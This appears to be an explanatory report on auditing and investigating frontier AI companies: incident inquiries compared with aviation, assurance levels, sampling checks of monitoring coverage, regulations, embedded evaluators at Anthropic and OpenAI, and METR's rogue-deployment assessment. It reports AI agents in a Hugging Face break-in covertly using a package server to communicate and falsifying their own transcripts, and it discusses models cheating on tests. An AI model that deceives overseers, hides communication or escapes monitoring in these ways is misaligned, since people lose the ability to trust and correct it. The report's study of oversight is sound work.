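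An investigation of this kind would ask what happened, much as the one at OpenAI did, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the root cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI met only part of this standard:

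| Access METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, on the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the scope |

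Retraining gives the strongest evidence about causes, because it shows whether the behaviour disappears when a suspected cause is removed. It also costs the most, and a company would probably agree to it only for very serious incidents. Searching the training records is cheaper. OpenAI has already done this for itself, so the main obstacle to giving outsiders the same access would be confidentiality.

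### How aviation investigates accidents

One of the LessWrong critics asked for "NTSB-level access", the kind the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. The NTSB works within rules that most countries share, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Under the annex, the country where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it, the investigating authority must be independent, and the investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Courts and regulators deal with blame separately.

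The NTSB can begin an investigation without the airline's agreement. It can inspect wreckage and records, and subpoena documents and testimony. Its findings about the cause of an accident are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, though factual reports by its staff can be. This gives people somewhat less reason to withhold information, but does not fully protect them. If the crash looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI can take over.

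The NTSB makes manufacturers "parties" to its investigations because they know the aircraft best. Their engineers help examine the evidence and can propose findings, but the manufacturers have no vote on the cause and may not send lawyers. Critics have long worried that a manufacturer facing lawsuits will steer the investigators, but the NTSB often depends on its expertise. The NTSB does control what the parties may disclose. In 2024, Boeing, without permission, gave reporters details of the ongoing investigation into how a panel had blown off a 737 in flight, and the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering.

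Under Annex 13, a preliminary report is normally due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Other countries involved can comment on the draft and have any comments the investigators reject attached to the report, so readers can see the disagreement. When OpenAI and its outside investigators disagreed about wording, they settled it in private.

The final report usually includes recommendations. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt them, but the US Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. The NTSB then publishes whether it considers each response acceptable.

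| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Anthropic's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI, by agreement | Anthropic |
| How investigators get evidence | Legal powers | By asking | From their own systems |
| Who controls the published text | The NTSB | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Anthropic |
| Who follows up on fixes | The NTSB | Nobody, because fixes were outside the scope | Anthropic |

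The AI inquiries were fast enough. METR and Redwood published about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, only slightly later than a preliminary report on an air crash. But a crash also leads to a final report, and nobody has to produce one on the Hugging Face attack. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took almost two years to recover its flight recorders. French investigators published interim reports in the meantime and a final report in 2012.

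Accident investigators also examine the organisation operating the machine. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. An NTSB investigator would want to know what the staff had seen, what instructions they had and who else they had told. OpenAI disclosed the decision, but its agreement with METR and Redwood kept them from examining OpenAI's response.

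The lack of follow-up leaves some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims untested. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. It also says it used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. An outside body that tracked recommendations could test the system on new cases and publish the result. OpenAI's plan for handling future incidents sets out when staff must escalate a problem and who can stop a test, but it does not commit the company to an outside investigation.

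Legal powers would not solve every problem that METR and Redwood faced. In the 2024 panel case, the NTSB wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory. Boeing said it could not find a record of the work, and the security video from that day had been overwritten. Likewise, a subpoena could not recover an agent's real commands if the only log shows false ones.

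## What external assurance verifies, and which rules require it

External assurance, unlike an accident investigation, starts with a company's own claim, often when nobody knows of a problem. Accountants have long checked the claims in company accounts, and now also check claims about carbon emissions and data security.

### From a claim to a conclusion

International accounting standards describe three parties to an assurance engagement: the company that makes the claim, the assessor, and the people who will rely on the result. The assessor needs a definite claim, criteria for judging it, and enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The assessor then writes a report that states the conclusion and the level of confidence behind it.

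The criteria for judging a claim are easy to overlook. Evidence can't settle the claim "our model is safe", because nobody has said what would count as safe. "Our model refused at least 95 per cent of the requests in this test set" is a narrower claim, but two competent assessors with the same records should reach the same conclusion about it. Under the accounting standards, an assessor who can't find suitable criteria is supposed to decline the work.

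If an auditor checks a company's half-year accounts, it usually gives only *limited assurance*. The auditor questions managers, looks for figures that don't fit, and reports that it found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. The yearly accounts get *reasonable assurance*, which takes much more work. The auditor tests samples of transactions, checks balances directly with banks and examines the company's controls. It then gives an opinion, though not a guarantee, that the accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions.

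An audit that finds nothing wrong means little if the assessor hardly looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every AI audit should state its level of assurance, so that readers know how far they can rely on it.

### Testing a claim about monitoring

Suppose a company says, "Our monitors cover all internal agent use." An assessor can't test this claim until the company defines "cover" and "internal use." "Cover" could mean that a monitor reads every step or that it might read any of them. Anthropic's full-context monitor, for instance, read only a sample of agents' steps. "Internal use" might exclude contractors or test runs.

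Say the company settles on a narrower claim: the monitoring system received the full record of every agent run that staff or contractors started between 1 October and 31 December. The assessor could then make these checks:

| Question | Evidence | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know about every run? | Records of which computers ran which models | Model activity that matches no listed run |
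| Did the monitoring system receive each run? | A random sample of runs, looked up in the monitor's records | A missing or partial record |
| Does monitoring work wherever staff can start an agent? | Harmless test runs from each scaffold and computing cluster | A test run that never reaches the monitor |
| Was the system on throughout? | The history of its settings and its daily counts | A day when the count falls but agent use does not |
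| Is anyone exempt? | The list of exemptions, and interviews with staff | An exemption that the company did not disclose |

The company could also sign a statement that the claim is true. Auditors call this a written representation and treat it as weak evidence, though it makes a named person responsible for the claim.

The assessor has to draw the random sample from the computing records and then look for each run in the monitor's records. A sample drawn from the monitor's records would always give a perfect result, because it could never include a run the monitor missed.

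Suppose there were 400,000 runs in the three months, and the assessor finds all 300 sampled runs in the monitor's records. By the rule of three, the share of missing runs is probably below 1 per cent, but that could still be nearly 4,000 runs. If two of the 300 are missing, the claim is false as written, and the share of missing runs could be as high as 2 per cent.

Random sampling is especially likely to miss a small, concentrated gap. If one exempt employee started 40 of the 400,000 runs, a sample of 300 would have a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. Anthropic's unmonitored agent on a sensitive computing cluster was a gap of this kind. The assessor therefore needs to check the exemptions and the most sensitive systems directly, as well as sampling the rest.

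After these checks, the assessor might be able to give reasonable assurance that the monitor received at least 99 per cent of runs and every run on a named list of sensitive systems. An assessor who had only interviewed staff and read the documentation could give limited assurance at most. Neither conclusion would cover whether the monitor detects misbehaviour or whether staff act on its warnings, which need separate tests.

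### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and many of his co-authors work for organisations that promote audits or evaluate AI models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access and scope | What could still escape notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, tested through its programming interface with and without safety filters; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
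| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems in greater depth; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal workings; training data; major decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
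| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor would check the claim about monitoring differently at each level. An AAL-1 auditor would probably read a description of the monitoring system, interview the people who run it and accept most of their answers. An AAL-2 auditor could take the sample of 300 runs, but would assume that the company had not doctored the computing records. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the records continuously and could look into any cluster or team. Only an AAL-4 auditor would try to rule out the possibility that the company was deliberately hiding some of its computers.

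AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work but are less likely to catch fraud. An ordinary audit of yearly accounts goes further, because the auditor is expected to look for material fraud as well as error. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it still provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

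They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A company could count as "most advanced", they suggest as an example, if within the past year it had produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

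The paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. It said that with enough early investment, they might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively. The main obstacle is proving that nothing is missing from the evidence. An employee can switch off a safety filter in seconds or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor who has seen every document might find no trace of either.

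One partial answer is *compute accounting*, tracking how a company uses its computing power and comparing the total with the work it has declared. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and can account for 98 per cent of their use over three months. The missing 2 per cent could keep 2,000 chips running the whole time, perhaps on a model the auditor has never heard of. The accounting would have to be very precise to be useful at the highest levels.

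Auditors would also need ways to check secret information without taking it away. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about its data, such as that a model went through a particular training process, without revealing the data. These proofs still need too much computing power for the largest models. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried running evaluations inside secure hardware that protected both sides' information, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

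The four levels mainly address the risk that a company might deceive its auditor. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models would not be capable of very sophisticated scheming against an audit for at least a few months. By July, OpenAI's agents had put false entries into some of their transcripts, so even an honest company could give its auditor a false log. An auditor who relies on samples of logs at AAL-2 would benefit from comparing some of them with a separate record.

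### Why auditors look beyond the model

An auditor can test a model thoroughly and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

An auditor may test the best-known model and never see a riskier one. An audit limited to released models, for example, would not cover any internal use of a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. An audit can also go out of date when the company changes a setting. Some settings may affect only some users. A test of Anthropic's biological-misuse filter on the public product would not have shown that the filter was off for some vendors' traffic.

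A system may be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out as an agent in steps that each look harmless. Similarly, a company may guard its public service well but leave its model files poorly protected, and a thief who copied the files could run the model without the company's filters.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should study the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the company's decision-making together. Understanding how the company makes decisions helps an auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a safety report is less reliable if its author was under pressure to approve a launch, and the auditor may learn about that pressure only by talking to staff.

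The authors admit that auditing a whole company is hard in practice. A short audit that tries to cover everything may not examine anything properly. An AAL-1 audit of a single system is still useful, as long as the report states clearly that readers can learn little from it about the rest of the company.

### The AEF-1 operating conditions

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for how evaluators work. It does not define how safe a model should be. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies each part.

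Evaluators need enough access and resources. SecureBio asks for both the model customers will use and a version without safety training or filters. The second version shows what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it reports this publicly.

The standard also covers conflicts of interest. SecureBio sometimes charges companies for the cost of running its tests, but its payment never depends on the results, and it discloses who paid. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and writes its own public reports, which describe the tests, settings, results and model versions it used.

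A company can review the report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but it cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

Under additional rules of its own, SecureBio keeps a set of test questions that it never shares, and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it does share. A much higher score on the shared questions would suggest that a model had seen them in training.

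AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, at least as SecureBio applies it. An evaluator with poor access can apparently still meet the standard by reporting that its access was poor. This helps readers recognise a weak assessment but does not strengthen it. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, which should make them easier to compare with those of other evaluators.

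### What the rules require in December 2026

Laws and agreements can require a company to keep records, report incidents, let outsiders evaluate its models, or hire an auditor to check whether it follows its own policies or the law. Most current rules do not require an audit.

| Rule | Status | Records | Incident reports | External evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No dated commitment | No dated commitment | No dated commitment | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
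| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Keep the full text of any published document with redactions for five years | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Disclose any use of outside evaluators | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Within 72 hours | Much as in California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Required | Much as in California | Yearly from 2028 |
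| EU AI Act | Law, in force for general-purpose models | Technical documentation | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The company must test its models; the Commission may test them too | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Keep documentation for at least ten years | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | No fixed duty |

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

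The original Accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to several deadlines in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

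The companies have agreed to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place, but they have not agreed when the auditors must finish. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have few criteria to work with, unless the contract supplies some. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very light review.

The US government also encourages outside testing without requiring it. A June 2026 executive order asks developers of advanced models to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

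California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework has to describe how the company uses outside assessors, and the report has to describe how much those assessors were involved. A company that makes little use of outside assessors can comply by accurately reporting that. These companies must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

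SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not meet the definition.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois law follow California's closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds a requirement that, from 1 January 2028, companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. They must also publish summaries of these audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The maximum penalty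 for breaking the law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois audit tests whether a company follows its own published framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor can check a company's promise that monitors will read every internal agent run, but will have much less to check if the company promises only "appropriate monitoring". The law could therefore give companies a reason to promise less, though the public could criticize a vague framework.

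In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. The Act does not require companies to hire outside evaluators, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Draft rules from earlier in 2026 would let the Commission examine a model's weights and the computers that run it, and would give it the same access as the company's own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supports this because testing through a programming interface cannot reveal some of the most serious risks.

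The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further but is voluntary. Companies that sign it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while others must find their own. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Evaluators should have adequate access, information and time, but the code leaves room for argument about what is adequate. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens makes a related complaint on AVERI's website that such rules demand security and privacy in audits but offer little guidance on how to achieve them.

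The code also comes closest to requiring transcripts. When a signatory reports to the EU's AI Office on a model, it must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples show what a test looks like, but they can easily miss occasional cheating. If a model cheated in 10 per cent of its runs, five random transcripts would contain no cheating 59 per cent of the time.

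### Objections to outside audits

Auditors of frontier AI have no agreed criteria that are detailed enough, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing resources for evaluating AI guide an assessor through the whole process. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives governments' shared advice for third-party evaluators. But it does not cover agent testing or *red-teaming* (trying to make a system fail), two of the areas where auditors most need guidance.

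Some detailed criteria do exist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell an auditor to check whether a company has an audit policy, when it last reviewed the policy and whether it has trained the relevant staff. These points are easy to verify, but a company could pass all three checks even if its monitors missed most misbehaviour.

Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can start with companies' own policies, existing laws and good industry practice, and ask experts to fill the gaps. They want the goals of an audit to stay stable while the tests change with the technology. This is a reasonable way to begin, and the claim about monitoring shows that an assessor can do useful work without a general definition of safety. But it helps less in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, which is the most important decision, because that also depends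 on how much risk people are willing to accept.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. A good team needs to understand AI evaluation, computer security, company governance and sometimes biology, and many people with these skills work for AI companies or own shares in them. The proponents suggest that large audit firms could work with specialist evaluators, and that university researchers could train for part-time work. They also want auditors to be accredited so that buyers can tell who is competent.

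All of this will take time, and the Accord gives six companies only until the end of December 2026. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that requiring more audits than qualified people can carry out encourages corner-cutting. Illinois gives auditors longer to prepare, with about 18 months between the signing of its law and the start of the audit requirement. The EU code excuses companies that cannot find an evaluator, which is realistic, but a shortage of evaluators could leave the newest models without an outside test.

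Audits could also create false comfort. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model may respond differently to the same request on another day and that companies often change their systems, so a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently now. Financial audits have long had a related problem, because many people assume a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard both passed audits before they collapsed.

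Proponents respond that each conclusion can carry an expiry date or a list of conditions. For example, an audit of a monitoring system might lapse when the company introduces a new scaffold. The auditor would need to learn about the change promptly, and at AAL-1 would usually depend on the company to report it. Readers would also have to notice the conditions, and a company has much more reason to advertise that it passed an audit than to mention that the audit covered one model for three weeks.

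For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold in the Illinois law, an AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1 per cent of revenue and an AAL-2 audit 0.2 per cent or more. These figures come from people who favour audits, and may not include the time the company's own safety staff would spend answering the auditors' questions. Brundage and colleagues hope that automation will bring costs down, and recommend the more expensive levels only where a mistake would do great harm. Nobody has yet measured how much harm an audit prevents, so it is unclear whether the money is well spent.

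Outside assessments need someone to fund them, even if their cost is modest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable support for them as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund.

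## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Assessors can't check a claim about training or monitoring without records that only the company holds. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model and saw few of these records. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors work inside their companies, but OpenAI's terms are much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

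### Why testing the model was not enough

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Each outside team used its own methods to reach a conclusion about one kind of ability, and the results supplemented OpenAI's own evaluations.

Tests like these can show what a model can do. But Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around the model as on its abilities. An outsider can't learn by testing the model whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it, or what staff do when a monitor raises a warning.

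Evaluation awareness also makes tests less reliable, so Apollo Research (2026) asks for deeper access, including *white-box* access, which lets an assessor study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. An assessor inside the company may also be able to read transcripts of the model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that outside evaluators also lack the time and model access for rigorous tests.

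Reviews of company documents were a partial step toward having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers working this way can test the company's reasoning, but they have to know what to ask for.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 increased the pressure for stronger measures. In September, leaders of frontier AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some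 is commercially sensitive. It would rather show the information to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators about the information it can't see.

### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The first table compares what each team can examine. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

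| Agreement | Staff and duration | Subject | Models and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Risk assessments | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
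| METR at OpenAI | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
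| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers; duration — | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings |

The second table covers the conditions of the work. The payment and interview entries for METR at Anthropic come from METR's study of AI research there, which began in August, before the October agreement.

| Agreement | Payment | Redaction | Employee interviews | Appeal |
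|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None; free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | About 15 | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | — | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Pre-approved staff; others after OpenAI has been told | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| METR at OpenAI | — | OpenAI can redact confidential information | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
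| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | — | OpenAI contact, then executives, then a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | OpenAI can redact confidential information | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes it as nearly equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot block METR's staff from publishing their conclusions, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

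The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay a report. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a weakness that attackers could use. It does more harm when the report concerns a model OpenAI is about to launch, because the findings could arrive too late to inform the launch decision.

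Transluce has the most detailed published terms. It can ask for more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will be able to test at least one internal-only model, but it has agreed not to publish any results about such models. This limit matters because risks from unreleased models were one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints directly to that committee.

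Goodfire's role is different because it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make training safer, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could still improve OpenAI's models, but outsiders will learn less from it about whether a particular safety claim is true.

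Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule limiting what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that a team ignored a monitor's warnings for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls *attestation*, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

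The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours and misunderstandings, and a careful assessor would want to check an employee's story anyway. But it also gives the company some control over criticism that exists only in employees' memories. If an employee who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee who is afraid of managers therefore has much less reason to come forward than a pilot reporting to NASA, which removes the pilot's name before anyone else sees the report.

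### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four teams seemed really able to talk to employees. None of the teams can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Anthropic's staff use Slack to report strange model behaviour, and if OpenAI's staff do the same, the assessors will miss some of the earliest signs of trouble.

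OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad may well be right about depth, since many employees of an AI company probably can't read the raw reasoning of an unreleased model or inspect the records of its largest training run. But an employee can ask a colleague an unplanned question or come across a problem nobody had listed. OpenAI's terms largely exclude that kind of discovery, so they fall short of the pledge even if the material they cover is very sensitive.

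The limits have already caused a dispute between Apollo and OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had earlier said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

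The dispute matters because one of the four claims Apollo has to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Supporting that claim requires records from a large part of OpenAI's internal use, so records from one stage of one model's training are not enough, however closely Apollo reads them. Researchers at Nightingale said the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definitive result, though Apollo would be free to explain why.

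Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he says they don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

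### The Frontier Risk Report

The widest exercise so far, a METR pilot, took place before any of these agreements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments.

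METR assessed whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into *means* (what harmful things agents were able to do), *motive* (whether they might try), and *opportunity* (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. It expected this conclusion to become substantially less reassuring within months as models improved.

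The report assessed companies rather than individual models, which suits risks from internal use. METR designed the process so that it could be repeated periodically, and a repeat was tentatively due in late 2026.

METR acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses, including that a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

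Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore learn little from the report about which of the four was the most careless. METR stands by its conclusions, but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

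### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's next major study examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 person-weeks, far more than the Hugging Face inquiry, which had three investigators on site for six days.

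Even so, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the eleven weeks also passed before Anthropic announced employee-like access on 15 October, so the study does not fully test that arrangement.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

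The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be little acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

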